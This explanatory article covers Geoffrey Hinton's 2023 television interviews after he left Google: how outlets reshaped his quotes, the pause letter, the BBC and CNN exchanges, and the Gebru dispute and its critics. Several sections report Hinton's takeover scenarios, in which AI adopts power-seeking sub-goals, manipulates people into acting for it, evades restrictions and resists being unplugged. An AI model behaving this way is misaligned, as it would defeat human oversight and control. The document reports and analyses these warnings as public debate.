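# Geoffrey Hinton's 2023 television interviews after leaving Google

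## Who Hinton is and when he appeared

Geoffrey Hinton (born 1947) is a British-Canadian computer scientist and cognitive psychologist whose research on artificial neural networks underlies most modern artificial intelligence. In May 2023 he left Google after ten years there and gave a series of television interviews in Britain and the United States. He warned that AI systems might soon become more intelligent than people and might then take control from them, which he called the existential threat. The BBC and CNN interviewed him in the first two days of the month, and two American public television programmes followed within a week. On 8 October the CBS programme 60 Minutes broadcast an edited segment about him. He did not receive the Nobel Prize in Physics, shared with John Hopfield of Princeton University, until 2024, so broadcasters in 2023 had to establish his standing in other ways.

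### Neural networks and chatbots

Much of what Hinton said on air rested on a comparison between the brain and software loosely modelled on it. The brain's basic unit is the neuron, a cell that receives signals and sends them on. Neurons "go ping" when they get enough input, as Hinton put it to David Remnick in WNYC Studios' *Geoffrey Hinton*. For most neurons, that input is pings from other neurons.

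An artificial neural network is a computer program that imitates this arrangement in simplified form. Nodes, each holding a number, take the place of neurons, and connections link them. Each connection has a strength, or weight, a number that sets how much one node affects the next. For example, a node might receive the value 1 from each of two others, over connections with strengths of 0.8 and −0.3. It multiplies each value by the connection's strength, adds the results to get 0.5, and passes on a signal that depends on that sum. If the first strength were 0.2, the sum would be −0.1, and the same input would lead to a different output. Programmers usually arrange the nodes in layers. The first layer might take in the brightness of each dot in a photograph, and the last might give the answer "cat".

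The connection strengths typically start out random, and training adjusts them. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *The Nobel Prize in Physics 2024* (2024) gives a very simple version of the rule, in which connections between nodes that are active at the same time get stronger and others get weaker. The networks behind chatbots depend on a more elaborate method, backpropagation, which Hinton helped to develop. According to *Neural Net Worth*, a Communications of the ACM profile of Hinton and two colleagues, this algorithm calculates the error at the output and carries it back toward the input. If a network labels a cat "dog", the algorithm works backward through the layers to compute how much each connection contributed to the mistake, then shifts each strength slightly in the direction that would have reduced it. The process repeats over a very large number of examples.

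The network's knowledge is therefore stored in its connection strengths. Engineers can copy those numbers to a second machine to create another network with the same knowledge, which no one can do with a brain. It is also very hard to tell from the numbers how the network reaches a particular answer. Hinton used both facts in his interviews. In PBS News Hour's *'Godfather of AI' on dangers technology poses to society* (2023), he said that a human brain has about 100 trillion connections, while the digital systems have only a trillion.

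A chatbot such as ChatGPT runs on a very large network of this kind, called a language model, which its makers have trained on enormous quantities of text. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, was the best-known model when Hinton left Google, whose own chatbot was called Bard. In the main stage of training, the network receives a stretch of text and predicts the next word or piece of a word. Backpropagation then adjusts the strengths of the network's connections according to how far the prediction was from what actually followed. Further training teaches the model to respond helpfully to requests. To answer a question, the model produces a likely next word, adds it to the text and predicts again until the reply is complete. This is why people often compare chatbots to the autocomplete function on a phone, a comparison that came up on both Amanpour and Company in May and 60 Minutes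 in October.

### From Edinburgh to Google

Hinton came to artificial intelligence from experimental psychology, in which he took a degree at Cambridge in 1970, according to his University of Toronto biography. He began graduate work in Edinburgh in 1972, when neural networks were in disrepute. Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert had published *Perceptrons*, a book about an early kind of network, in 1969, and many in the field took it to show that such devices were nonsense. "It didn't actually say that," Hinton told Communications of the ACM, "but that's how the community interpreted the book". His doctoral adviser told him to drop the idea before it ruined his career, according to CBS News' *"Godfather of Artificial Intelligence" Geoffrey Hinton on the promise, risks* (2023). Smithsonian Magazine's *The 'Godfather of A.I.' Now Warns of Its Dangers* repeats Hinton's recollection that their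 weekly meetings sometimes ended in a shouting match. He received his doctorate in 1978.

Hinton then held posts in Sussex, San Diego and Pittsburgh before a long career in Toronto, interrupted by three years in London around the turn of the century. In the 1980s he was one of several researchers who introduced backpropagation. The prejudice against neural networks persisted. Yann LeCun, who later became a leading figure in the field, recalled reading a paper of Hinton's written in coded language to get around the taboo.

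Opinion of neural networks turned in 2012, when Hinton and two students used one to win the ImageNet challenge by a wide margin. The contest involved identifying objects in photographs. Hinton had believed in the method for forty years by then, and he attributed the change to larger datasets and faster processors. That same year he founded DNNresearch with the graduate students Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever. Google bought the company in March 2013 for an undisclosed price, as *Google buys machine learning startup* (2013) noted. Later coverage puts the price at $44 million, including Prakash's report for Fortune, *'The Godfather of A.I.' just quit Google* (2023).

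From 2013 to 2023 Hinton worked half-time for Google, where he became a vice president and engineering fellow, and he kept his ties to the University of Toronto. He was past the usual retirement age when he left Google in May 2023.

In 2019 the Association for Computing Machinery gave Hinton, LeCun and Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal the 2018 Turing Award, which journalists often call the Nobel Prize of computing. Some programmes and articles date the award to 2018 and others to 2019. The association called the three men "fathers of the deep-learning revolution", according to Mila's *Yoshua Bengio is awarded the 'the Nobel Prize of computing'*. Deep learning is learning in networks with many layers.

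The nickname "godfather of AI" is close to that phrase, and journalists have applied it to more than one of the three. CBS (2023) called Hinton "a godfather of artificial intelligence" in the description of its March interview. The BBC's *AI 'godfather' Geoffrey Hinton warns of dangers as he quits Google*, which accompanied his BBC interview, opens by describing him as "widely seen as the godfather" and later calls Bengio "another so-called godfather". CNN, Amanpour and Company and 60 Minutes called Hinton "the godfather". The singular obscures a disagreement among the three men. LeCun, who has the same claim to the title, told MIT Technology Review that he completely disagreed with the idea that machines would dominate humans simply because they were smarter. The three had also responded differently to a public appeal earlier that spring, which interviewers kept bringing up with Hinton.

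### The pause letter

The appeal was *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation concerned with large-scale risks from technology. It called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The signatories wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include all key actors, with governments imposing a moratorium if the laboratories did not act quickly. During the pause, laboratories and independent experts were to write shared safety rules, which outside experts would audit. Its reasons ranged from propaganda and lost jobs to the "loss of control of our civilization", which is very close to what Hinton meant by the existential threat.

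The letter asked for less than many summaries of it suggest. It states that it does not mean a pause on AI development in general. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause*, published on 31 March 2023, adds that companies could keep offering the systems already on the market and that the pause would affect only a very small number of developers. The organisers conceded that "more powerful than GPT-4" had no exact meaning and suggested measuring the amount of computation used in training. Prakash nevertheless described the letter as a call for a ban on developing advanced AI, and on CNN Hinton called it a petition to stop working on AI.

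Institute staff wrote the letter in consultation with Bengio and the computer scientist Stuart Russell, among others. The signatories included Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. Bengio co-signed on 29 March, according to Mila's *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter*. Hinton did not sign, for reasons he gave in several of the interviews. LeCun did not sign either, although Smithsonian Magazine listed him among the signatories. IoT World Today's *Musk, Wozniak Support Pausing the Training of 'Powerful' AI* quotes LeCun's since-deleted tweet: "Nope. I did not sign this letter. I disagree with its premise."

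### The programmes

Hinton's television appearances began before he resigned from Google. CBS broadcast Brook Silva-Braga's interview with him on 25 March, five weeks before his resignation made the news. Asked about the chances of AI wiping out humanity, he said it was "not inconceivable".

After leaving Google, Hinton gave interviews to quite different kinds of news programme. BBC News, the news service of Britain's public broadcaster, published a video excerpt and a written report on its website. He also appeared on The Lead, a weekday afternoon news programme on the American cable channel CNN. Its presenter, Jake Tapper, moves quickly between subjects, and in the same hour he covered the southern border, the national debt and a series of stabbings in California. PBS NewsHour, the evening news programme of American public television, spends more time on fewer subjects, and its interviews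 commonly run for several minutes without interruption. Its presenter Geoff Bennett spoke to Hinton, who was in London, on 5 May, in an edition that also covered the coronation of King Charles and the end of the global COVID-19 emergency.

Amanpour and Company, also on PBS, consists mainly of long interviews. Christiane Amanpour presents it, but her colleague Hari Sreenivasan interviewed Hinton. The full programme, Amanpour and Company's *May 9, 2023* (2023), lasts a little over 55 minutes, and Hinton's interview takes up almost a third of it. Its other two subjects are a former member of the Russian parliament and a group of Swiss women campaigning on climate policy.

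60 Minutes is a CBS newsmagazine that shows pre-recorded, edited reports on Sunday evenings. A correspondent, in this case Scott Pelley, narrates each report and appears in it. Viewers hear selected interview answers between narration and filmed scenes, whereas the public television interviews let them follow Hinton from question to question.

| Date in 2023 | Programme | Interviewer | Format | Running time |
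|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 March | CBS | Brook Silva-Braga | Interview, before he left Google | Not stated |
| 1 May (recorded) | BBC News | Not named | Interview, used in a web video and a written report | Not stated |
| 2 May | CNN, The Lead | Jake Tapper | Interview in an afternoon news programme | Under 10 min; probably 4 to 5 min |
| 5 May | PBS NewsHour | Geoff Bennett | Interview in an evening news programme, with Hinton in London | 8 min 26 s |
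| 9 May | Amanpour and Company | Hari Sreenivasan | Long interview | 17 min 54 s |
| 8 October | CBS, 60 Minutes | Scott Pelley | Edited report with narration | About 13 min |

The running time for Amanpour and Company comes from the Boston public broadcaster GBH's listing, *Geoffrey Hinton Warns of the "Existential Threat" of AI* (2023), and the one for the October interview comes from CBS's own page, 60 Minutes' *AI "might take over" one day if it isn't developed responsibly* (2023). The Amanpour and Company interview of 9 May is the longest item on the list, nearly five minutes longer than the 60 Minutes segment.

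The BBC's video page dates its interview with Hinton to Monday, 1 May 2023, though some outlets date it to Tuesday. The timestamp on a reprint supports the BBC's date. The New Zealand broadcaster RNZ reprinted the BBC's report, with quotations from the interview, as *AI 'godfather' Geoffrey Hinton warns of dangers as he quits Google* (2023). The reprint is timestamped 14:07 on 2 May, which was shortly after 3 a.m. on Tuesday in London. The BBC must therefore have spoken to Hinton on Monday, the day The New York Times published the news of his resignation.

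The length given for Hinton's CNN interview is an estimate, because *The Lead with Jake Tapper* (2023) is a rush transcript, made quickly from the broadcast, with a time stamp only every few minutes. The item on Hinton begins at 16:42:07 and the next subject at 16:51:11, but part of that time is an advertising break. The 16:45:02 stamp falls about two-thirds of the way through the conversation, so if the two men talked at a steady pace, they finished before 16:47. Rush transcripts also contain mistakes in wording. In this one, Hinton worries about the use of AI for "manipulating electrics", where he almost certainly said "electorates". The transcript of his interview on Amanpour and Company, *Geoffrey Hinton Warns of the "Existential Threat" of AI* (2023), has "collection strengths" instead of "connection strengths".

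## How the story reached television

### The March interview on CBS

Brook Silva-Braga recorded his CBS interview with Hinton on 1 March 2023 at the Vector Institute, an AI research centre in Toronto, according to the video description that the Lifeboat Foundation (2023) reposted. CBS Saturday Morning aired it more than three weeks later. Hinton therefore spoke before OpenAI released GPT-4 and the pause letter appeared, while he still worked for Google.

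The answer that other outlets later repeated comes almost 28 minutes into the full recording. Hinton had just said that until quite recently he expected general-purpose AI to take 20 to 50 years, but now thought it might take 20 years or less. He would not completely rule out five. Silva-Braga asked whether a system much smarter than people could be dangerous, and Hinton turned to politics, saying he was not confident that Vladimir Putin would use AI to help people. He thought Putin would use autonomous lethal weapons immediately if he had them.

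Silva-Braga then asked what the chances were of AI "just wiping out humanity", and whether they could put a number on it. He called this "the most pointed version of the question" and said Hinton could laugh it off. Hinton replied that the chances were somewhere between "naught percent and 100 percent", and laughed. He added that it was "not inconceivable" and "that's all I'll say". He went on to say that if people were sensible, they would try to develop AI so that it did not happen, but that he worried about a political system that "needs everybody to be sensible".

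In the full exchange, Hinton declined to give a number, conceded that AI could wipe out humanity, and named politics as his worry. CBS was the first to shorten this. CBS News' *"Godfather Of Artificial Intelligence" Weighs In On The Past And Potential* (2023), the written report published the same day, leads with Hinton's comparison of AI to the Industrial Revolution, electricity "or maybe the wheel". Near the end, it presents the extinction question as one about the odds of AI "trying" to wipe out humanity, a word Silva-Braga had not used. It omits the joke about percentages and the remarks about being sensible, but softens the quote in other ways. Before the quote, Nick Frosst, a former protégé of Hinton's who co-founded the AI company Cohere, calls fears of a "Terminator"-style system overblown. Just after it, the report gives Hinton's concern about a handful of companies or governments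 gaining enormous power.

Coverage in May left out most of that context. *The 'Godfather of AI' has some regrets*, a newsletter item from The Peak, listed Hinton's concerns from The New York Times and added "not inconceivable" as the worst case. On 3 May Deseret News, a newspaper in Utah, wrote that CBS had asked Hinton whether AI had the potential to wipe out humanity, and that he had replied "It's not inconceivable" and "That's all I'll say." Silva-Braga had in fact asked for a probability, which Hinton's reply evaded. The reworded question made the same reply amount to a yes. Neither outlet reversed Hinton's meaning, since he did think extinction was possible, but readers could not tell that he had been avoiding a number.

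### The New York Times article

In the CBS interview, two months before his resignation made headlines, Hinton said that he had changed his mind about the timing. Broadcasters did not yet have a strong peg, the recent event that gives a news programme a reason to run an item that day. Cade Metz, a technology reporter at The New York Times, supplied one with an article published on Monday, 1 May. He had interviewed Hinton at length the week before, in the dining room of Hinton's house in Toronto. Hinton had given Google notice in April, and on the Thursday before publication he spoke by phone to Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google's parent company, Alphabet.

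Metz's article runs to 27 paragraphs, and their order matters because other newsrooms drew on the article heavily. The first few cover Hinton's resignation, his wish to speak freely and his partial regret for his life's work. His remark about "bad actors" comes in the seventh. Metz then describes the pause letter and a second warning, from 19 current and former leaders of an academic society for AI, and notes that Hinton signed neither. A biographical passage follows, which includes Hinton's decision to leave Carnegie Mellon University in the 1980s because he was reluctant to take Pentagon money.

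Hinton's concerns fill most of the last third of Metz's article. He compares the technology with what it was five years earlier and says to "take the difference and propagate it forwards". He describes a race that began when Microsoft added a chatbot to its Bing search engine and threatened Google's main business. His immediate concern is that false photos, videos and text will flood the internet, and after that he worries about jobs such as those of paralegals, personal assistants and translators. Metz does not report Hinton's fear for humanity until the 22nd paragraph, and adds that many other experts, and some of Hinton's students and colleagues, consider this threat hypothetical. At the end, Hinton recalls a justification he used to give for working on dangerous technology, which Metz writes he no longer gives. He would paraphrase Robert Oppenheimer, who led the American effort to build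 the atomic bomb, on the appeal of anything "technically sweet".

A reporter in a hurry could therefore write a complete story from the top of the article without reaching the part about the existential threat. The Daily Star's *'Godfather of AI' quits Google*, a short item in a Bangladeshi newspaper, covers bad actors, jobs and misinformation but not machines taking control. It also reports that Hinton told the Times that advances in AI posed "profound risks to society and humanity". In Metz's article, those words come from the pause letter, which Hinton had declined to sign.

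Broadcasters' websites emphasized different parts of the story. NY1's *Geoffrey Hinton, godfather of AI, leaves Google to warn about technology's risks* (2023), from a New York cable news channel, credited the Times as the first to report the resignation and highlighted the line about bad actors. DW's *AI 'godfather' quits Google and voices fears about the field* (2023), from Germany's international broadcaster, led with Hinton's call for scientists to make sure they can control AI. CNN's *AI pioneer quits Google to warn about the technology's 'dangers'* relied largely on what he had told Metz about jobs, truth and the pace of change.

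| Paragraph in the Times (of 27) | What Hinton told Metz | Some outlets that used it |
|---|---|---|
| 3–4 | He partly regrets his life's work, but somebody else would have done it | BBC, NY1, Prakash |
| 7 | It is hard to stop bad actors from using AI for bad things | BBC, NY1, The Daily Star, Prakash |
| 18 | The change over the past five years is a guide to what comes next | The Daily Star |
| 20 | People will no longer know what is true | CNN, DW, The Peak |
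| 21 | AI may take more than the drudge work | CNN, The Daily Star |
| 25 | Scientists should not scale AI up further until they know whether they can control it | DW |

Metz left television interviewers much to ask about. He reports Hinton's view that AI systems might be "a lot better" than the brain in some respects, but not the main reason Hinton gave elsewhere, which is that many copies of one network can share what each learns. He attributes the long-term danger to systems that learn unexpected behaviour from their data and run code they have written themselves. He does not mention sub-goals, the intermediate aims a system adopts because they help it achieve its given goal, though they were central to Hinton's explanation of why a machine might seek power.

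### Monday to Friday

The Times was first with the news, but other journalists already had access to Hinton. In *The godfather of AI*, an interview for the British magazine The Spectator, Ben Lazarus (2023) writes that the Times announced the resignation ten minutes before he met Hinton at a house in north London, so they must have arranged the meeting beforehand. Lazarus describes the house as Hinton's home, but it probably belonged to Hinton's sister, with whom Hinton was staying that week.

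Lazarus got a fuller account of the existential threat than Metz had printed. Hinton told him that a baby who keeps dropping its spoon is trying to get control of its mother, because control makes other goals easier to reach, and that AI systems would seek more power for the same reason. He also argued from evolution that if several highly capable systems existed and one was best at copying itself, it would displace the others, and being nice to humans might not help it do so. Lazarus also pressed him for the number that Silva-Braga had failed to get. Hinton again refused at first, then gave what he called a "very sloppy" summary of the philosopher Blaise Pascal, saying that someone who faces two alternatives and understands very little about them should say 50 per cent. This was more a statement of ignorance than a forecast, but it was much starker than "not inconceivable".

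MIT Technology Review published its own interview on Tuesday, so soon after the announcement that it had almost certainly prepared the interview in advance. The magazine also hosted EmTech Digital, the conference where Hinton spoke on Wednesday. "I'm sounding the alarm", he told the audience, according to MIT Sloan.

The BBC interviewed Hinton on Monday, within hours of the Times article, and asked him to elaborate on his remark there about "bad actors". The BBC's first written report was short. It later added more of the interview, a passage on the pause letter and a comment from Matt Clifford, the chairman of a British government research agency. RNZ reprinted the early version, while Fortune (2023) quoted a passage on Tuesday that appears only in the longer one. The same Fortune article dates Hinton's remark about bad actors to Monday, although he had made it to Metz the previous week.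 Prakash's earlier headline in Fortune had linked that remark to Hinton's regret with a "because" that is not in the Times article.

News agencies spread the quotations further. The Associated Press (AP), an American agency that supplies stories to thousands of outlets, combined lines from the BBC and MIT Technology Review in a report that The Christian Science Monitor published as *Heed the warning signs?* Hinton declined to comment further to AP on Tuesday and pointed to the conference the next day, but that same Tuesday he spoke to Jake Tapper on CNN and to Marco Werman of The World, a public radio programme. AP later based an explainer on the MIT Technology Review interview. *The 'godfather of AI' says he's scared tech will get smarter* (Hamilton, 2023) relays Hinton's suggestion that an agreement like the 1997 Chemical Weapons Convention might be a first step against AI weapons.

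CNN quoted the Times on Monday and aired its own interview with Hinton on Tuesday. The interview was the fifth of six items in the heading of CNN's transcript for that hour, after a Senate hearing on the Supreme Court justices. CNN then published a web article based on the interview, Jennifer Korn's *Why the 'Godfather of AI' decided he had to 'blow the whistle'*, whose headline uses a phrase from the broadcast.

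There was new AI news on Thursday, three days after the resignation. Vice President Kamala Harris met the heads of four AI companies at the White House as the administration announced measures on the technology's risks. The White House's *Readout of White House Meeting with CEOs on Advancing Responsible Artificial Intelligence* (2023) names them as Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Pichai, with whom Hinton had discussed his departure a week earlier. AP reported that President Joe Biden dropped in and told them that their work had "enormous potential and enormous danger".

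The meeting gave PBS NewsHour a second topical reason for its interview with Hinton on Friday. The programme's description of the clip begins with a week in which concerns about AI "resonated loudly in Washington and around the world", and only then mentions that Hinton had quit. On Monday the story had been about his resignation, but by Friday the programme could present him as a leading voice on a question the government was already dealing with.

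### Why one exclusive supplied so many programmes

The Times had an exclusive only until it published the story. Hinton confirmed his departure on Twitter that Monday, in a post that also disputed Metz's account of his motives, and Google confirmed it too. Other newsrooms could then report the resignation without relying on the Times. They could also interview Hinton, who could repeat his warnings and answer questions about anything Metz had left unexplained.

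People could also understand the news without knowing anything about neural networks. Jeff Clune, a computer scientist at the University of British Columbia who advises Google DeepMind, told Toronto Life in *Rage Against the Machine* that people took notice because they rarely see someone change sides. Hinton had expressed much of the same change of mind in the March interview, but he had not yet resigned. The resignation was not the only thing that had changed, since GPT-4 and the pause letter had raised interest in AI in the meantime. Hinton also told Metz that he had not wanted to criticise Google or other companies publicly until he had quit, so he may simply have been less available in April.

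Alex Hern (2023), in *We've discovered the secret of immortality*, a Guardian interview published on Friday, reports that Hinton had been refusing an interview request every two minutes since Monday. He agreed to speak to The Guardian because he had read it for 60 years. He was also putting off Bernie Sanders, Chuck Schumer, Elon Musk and the White House until he had more time. The rate is probably a joke or a description of the busiest hours, since it would amount to a thousand refusals in less than a day and a half. Toronto Life later put the total at more than a thousand requests over several months. Even at that lower rate, most of the journalists who wanted to question him could not, and had to rely, as AP did, on what he had told someone else.

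## The BBC and CNN interviews

### The BBC interview

The BBC's report on its interview of 1 May quotes Hinton's answers but mentions only one of the questions. His main claim was that GPT-4 "eclipses a person in the amount of general knowledge it has", by a long way, but does not reason as well. He said it could already do simple reasoning. A language model can hold facts about thousands of diseases, laws and films, more than anyone could learn in a lifetime, and still fail a puzzle that takes several steps. Hinton expected things to get better "quite fast". As far as he could tell, chatbots were not yet more intelligent than people, but he thought they soon might be.

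The BBC introduced these remarks by writing that chatbots "could soon overtake the level of information that a human brain holds". But Hinton said that GPT-4 already knew more than any person, and he expected chatbots to become more intelligent than people soon. A commentary at the end of the BBC's report further blurs the distinction between knowledge and intelligence by treating ChatGPT as part of "the rise of AGI". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means a system that can match people at most intellectual tasks, and Hinton had just said that GPT-4 could not match them at reasoning.

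Hinton also explained why chatbots have such broad knowledge. Engineers can train many copies of one network on different material and then combine what the copies have learned. He compared this to 10,000 people who all know something as soon as one of them learns it. The comparison does not show that chatbots' reasoning will catch up. Hinton based that prediction on the recent rate of progress.

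In the one question in its report, the BBC asked Hinton to elaborate on the "bad actors" he had mentioned to the Times. He described "a kind of worst-case scenario, kind of a nightmare scenario", in which someone like Putin gave robots the ability to create their own sub-goals. The robots might eventually arrive at a sub-goal such as "I need to get more power". Hinton had also used Putin as an example on CBS in March, but there he was worried about weapons that Putin would use on purpose. In the scenario he gave the BBC, the robots make their own decisions, which the person who gave them that ability may not have wanted.

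The second step does not need a bad actor. A well-meaning company that let its system choose its own sub-goals would run the same risk. The BBC left out Hinton's explanation of why a robot would seek power, which he gave Lazarus the same day in his story of the baby and the spoon. A reader of the BBC's report could therefore think the main danger was dictators with robots, but Hinton thought the problem was much more general.

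Hinton also told the BBC that he expected AI to bring many more benefits than risks "in the shorter term". He did not think people should stop developing it, partly because China would gain a lead if the United States stopped. He described himself as an expert on the science, not policy, and said the government was responsible for making sure that developers put "a lot of thought into how to stop it going rogue".

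### Jake Tapper's questions

CNN's interview the next afternoon was live and short. Hinton speaks a little over 400 words in the rush transcript, about a quarter of them in one answer on whether China and the United States could reach an agreement. Tapper spoke seven times between his introduction and his thanks.

| Tapper's question | Hinton's answer |
|---|---|
| How could AI kill humans? | A much smarter AI would be very good at manipulating people and would find ways around restrictions |
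| What should people do: pull the plug, or add far more restrictions? | It is not clear that anyone can solve the problem, and he does not think progress can stop |
| Does he wish he had stood behind whistleblowers such as Timnit Gebru? | Their concerns were different and less "existentially serious", and it is easier to speak after leaving |
| Does he agree with Steve Wozniak that AI probably needs some regulation? | Yes |
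| What should the regulation look like? | He is not an expert on regulation and does not have the solutions |
| Should companies and governments meet to set rules, and how can anyone guard against bad actors or rogue nations? | Election manipulation and robot warfare are very hard to prevent, but countries might cooperate against an AI takeover |
| Will technology companies help, or do they have too much money and power at stake? | They are the people most likely to see how to keep AI under control |

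In his first question, Tapper said Hinton had warned that AI might manipulate people or even "figure out a way to kill humans", and asked how it could. Tapper gave no source for this. Hinton had said something similar in March, when he called it "not inconceivable" that AI would wipe out humanity, but he was answering a question that used those words. On CNN he never used the word "kill". He talked about machines "taking over" and "getting control over us", and his answer to Tapper's first question was about how a machine could escape control.

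Hinton answered that an AI much smarter than people would be good at manipulation because it would have learned that from them, and that it would know how to program, so it could get around the restrictions people put on it. He also said there are few examples of a more intelligent thing being controlled by a less intelligent one. The rush transcript has "a few examples", but Korn's article for CNN quotes him as saying "very few examples", which must be right, since if such cases were common, people would have more reason to expect to control a smarter machine.

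Hinton did not explain on CNN how manipulation could lead to killing. He gave something like an explanation the next day at EmTech Digital, where he spoke by video from his home. In the AP report *A wave of A.I. luminaries are sending out grim warnings*, O'Brien (2023) quotes him telling the audience that AI systems will have learned to manipulate people from all the novels ever written and from "everything Machiavelli ever wrote". Even if the systems could not pull levers themselves, Hinton said, "they can certainly get us to pull levers". An AI with no robots or weapons could do physical harm by persuading people with access to them to act for it. On CNN, Hinton also did not explain why an AI would seek control, since he did not mention sub-goals, or why he now expected machines to overtake people.

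The claim was easy to dismiss without those steps. Aidan Gomez, the chief executive of Cohere, in which Hinton had invested, told O'Brien that warnings of this kind relied on "extraordinary leaps of imagination and reasoning". He thought the idea that language models would somehow get access to nuclear weapons and cause an extinction was unproductive and harmful to practical policy work. Hinton's argument about levers is a partial reply to Gomez, because the machine would not need direct access to anything. It does not address his other complaint, that such fears were detached from what the models of 2023 could do, though Hinton was talking about much smarter systems.

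Tapper's second question contained four questions. One was whether people needed to put "far more restrictions and backstops" on AI, although Hinton had just said that a smart enough system would find its way around restrictions. Hinton instead answered the question about pulling the plug, giving his reasons for not signing the pause letter.

Hinton and Wozniak also disagreed, though the clip did not make this clear. Wozniak had appeared on CNN that morning and called AI "another more powerful tool" that people would use for "really evil purposes". Tapper remarked that Hinton seemed to agree, and Hinton said that he did. He shared Wozniak's worry about misuse, and had said so to the Times. But a tool does what its user wants, and Hinton had come on the programme to describe the danger of an AI that stops doing what people want. Rules against fraud or propaganda would address Wozniak's concern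 but might do nothing about Hinton's. When Tapper asked what the regulation should look like, Hinton said he was "just a scientist who suddenly realized that these things are getting smarter than us".

Hinton ended that answer by saying, "I don't have the solutions, I wish I did". He had already told Tapper that he had no solution at present, and on Wednesday he told the EmTech audience that he wished he had "a nice simple solution" but was not sure there was one. This was consistent with what he had told the BBC about policy, and he may have felt it was the only honest answer. It made for an odd interview, because four of Tapper's seven questions asked what people should do or what form the rules should take.

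Tapper last asked whether technology companies were too invested in AI, financially and in terms of power, to be part of the solution. Hinton replied in one sentence that they were the people most likely to see how to keep it under control. His reply addressed the companies' ability but not their motives, which Tapper had asked about. It is consistent with what Hinton told the BBC, that governments were responsible for safety, since a company may have the best engineers for a job and still need someone else to make it do the job.

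### Timnit Gebru and Google

The third question was about a former colleague, Timnit Gebru. Gebru, a computer scientist, grew up in an Eritrean family in Ethiopia and came to the United States as a refugee in her teens. She trained as an electrical engineer, worked at Apple and then took up computer vision at Stanford. In a well-known study with Joy Buolamwini of MIT, she found that facial-analysis software misclassified darker-skinned women up to 34.7% of the time and white men 0.8% of the time, according to Rolling Stone India's *These Women Tried to Warn Us About AI* (2023). Google hired her in 2018 to lead its Ethical AI team with Margaret Mitchell, a specialist in algorithmic bias.

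Gebru left Google in December 2020, two years before ChatGPT was released, after a dispute over a paper on large language models that she had written with Mitchell and others. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* warned that models trained on enormous amounts of text from the web would repeat the prejudices in it. Other researchers had already shown this effect in GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, which completed "the man worked as" with "a car salesman at the local Wal-Mart" and "the woman worked as" with "a prostitute". The paper also covered the environmental harm of training such large systems.

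Simonite (2021) reports in *What Really Happened When Google Ousted Timnit Gebru* that in late November a Google executive, Megan Kacholia, told Gebru to retract the paper or remove her name and those of several members of her team. Kacholia told Gebru's manager, Samy Bengio, to read Gebru a document listing the paper's faults but not to send it to her. Gebru wrote a six-page response over Thanksgiving. The following Tuesday she offered to remove her name if Google told her who had reviewed the paper and set up a more transparent process. Otherwise, she would leave once she had made sure her team would be stable. That day she also wrote to an internal mailing list for women at Google Brain, the company's main AI laboratory, accusing Google of "silencing marginalized voices". Kacholia replied the next night that Google could not agree to Gebru's conditions and that her employment should end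 sooner than she had proposed.

Gebru says Google fired her, but Jeff Dean, then the head of Google's research division, told staff in an email that the company accepted "her decision to resign". Platformer's *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google* reproduces his email and hers. According to Simonite, Gebru had offered to resign under certain conditions and at a later date, and Google chose to end her employment immediately. That is closer to a dismissal than to an ordinary resignation, though Google could point to her own email.

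They also disagreed about the paper. Dean wrote that the authors had shared it for review only a day before the deadline, although Google required two weeks, and that it ignored research on making models more efficient and reducing bias. Gebru wrote that she had sent it to more than 30 researchers for feedback and had told the public relations and policy staff about it before she began. Both accounts are compatible with Simonite's statement that the paper had passed internal review, because Dean acknowledged that someone had approved it before it went to the conference, though he objected that the approval came too early.

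By 15 December more than 2,600 Google employees and 4,300 other people had signed a petition against Gebru's dismissal, according to MIT Technology Review (2020). Google fired Mitchell two months later, saying she had moved confidential documents out of the company. Simonite's sources inside Google said Mitchell had been using a script to collect her notes on alleged discrimination. Dean apologised in 2021 for how Google had handled Gebru's exit.

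Tapper said that Gebru "was forced out of Google for voicing his concerns", and asked whether Hinton wished he had stood behind the whistleblowers more. Hinton corrected him about her sex, and Tapper apologised. Hinton said that "they were rather different concerns from mine" and that it was easier to voice concerns "if you leave the company first". He added that the whistleblowers' concerns "aren't as existentially serious" as the idea of machines becoming more intelligent than people and taking over.

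Hinton did not say whether he wished he had done more, and neither he nor Tapper explained what Gebru's concerns were. Viewers heard only that they were different from Hinton's and less serious before Tapper introduced the clip of Wozniak. Those who did not know her work would not have learned from the interview that she had written about the dangers of the same kind of system Hinton was there to discuss.

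### Whittaker and other critics

Korn's article for CNN left the exchange out, but other journalists reported it. Fast Company asked Meredith Whittaker, the president of the Signal Foundation, which runs an encrypted messaging service, about both of Hinton's remarks. Whittaker had worked at Google and helped organise employees against Project Maven, a contract to build machine vision for American military drones. She says Google forced her out in 2019, while Google says she chose to leave.

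In Fast Company's *Researcher Meredith Whittaker says AI's biggest risk isn't 'consciousness'*, Whittaker called Hinton's interviews an "autumn-years redemption tour" by someone who "didn't really show up" when Gebru, Mitchell and others were taking risks much earlier in their careers. She argued that people can raise concerns effectively only if it is safe to do so, and that anyone who stays silent while a company punishes its critics is "tacitly endorsing" the punishment. In response to Hinton's point that it is easier to speak after leaving, she said, "If personal ease is your metric, then you're not wrong." But she did not think it was more effective, because employees who stay can refuse together to do the work, which a retired scientist cannot do.

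Whittaker's reply to Hinton shows that they disagreed partly because they understood "existentially serious" differently. Hinton meant a threat to humanity as a whole, in which machines take control from everyone. Whittaker was thinking of people whom AI already harmed, among them Black people, disabled people and workers in insecure jobs, and found it "stunning" that anyone would call those harms less than existential. She took his remark to mean "Those aren't existential to me." She said he had millions of dollars and investments in AI companies, and that only a "sci-fi fantasy" could threaten his position. Harms that ruin many people's lives without threatening the species can still deserve more attention than a threat to the species that is very unlikely or far away. Hinton's ranking depends on how likely a takeover is, and he gave Tapper no estimate.

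Whittaker did think it unlikely. She saw no evidence that large models had "the spark of consciousness", and pointed out that people could still unplug the servers. The first objection doesn't address the argument Hinton made on CNN, where he said nothing about consciousness. A program can look for ways around a restriction whether or not it has experiences. The second objection is stronger, and she was plainly right about the chatbots of May 2023. Hinton would presumably answer that a much smarter system could talk people out of unplugging it, but he had not said so to Tapper.

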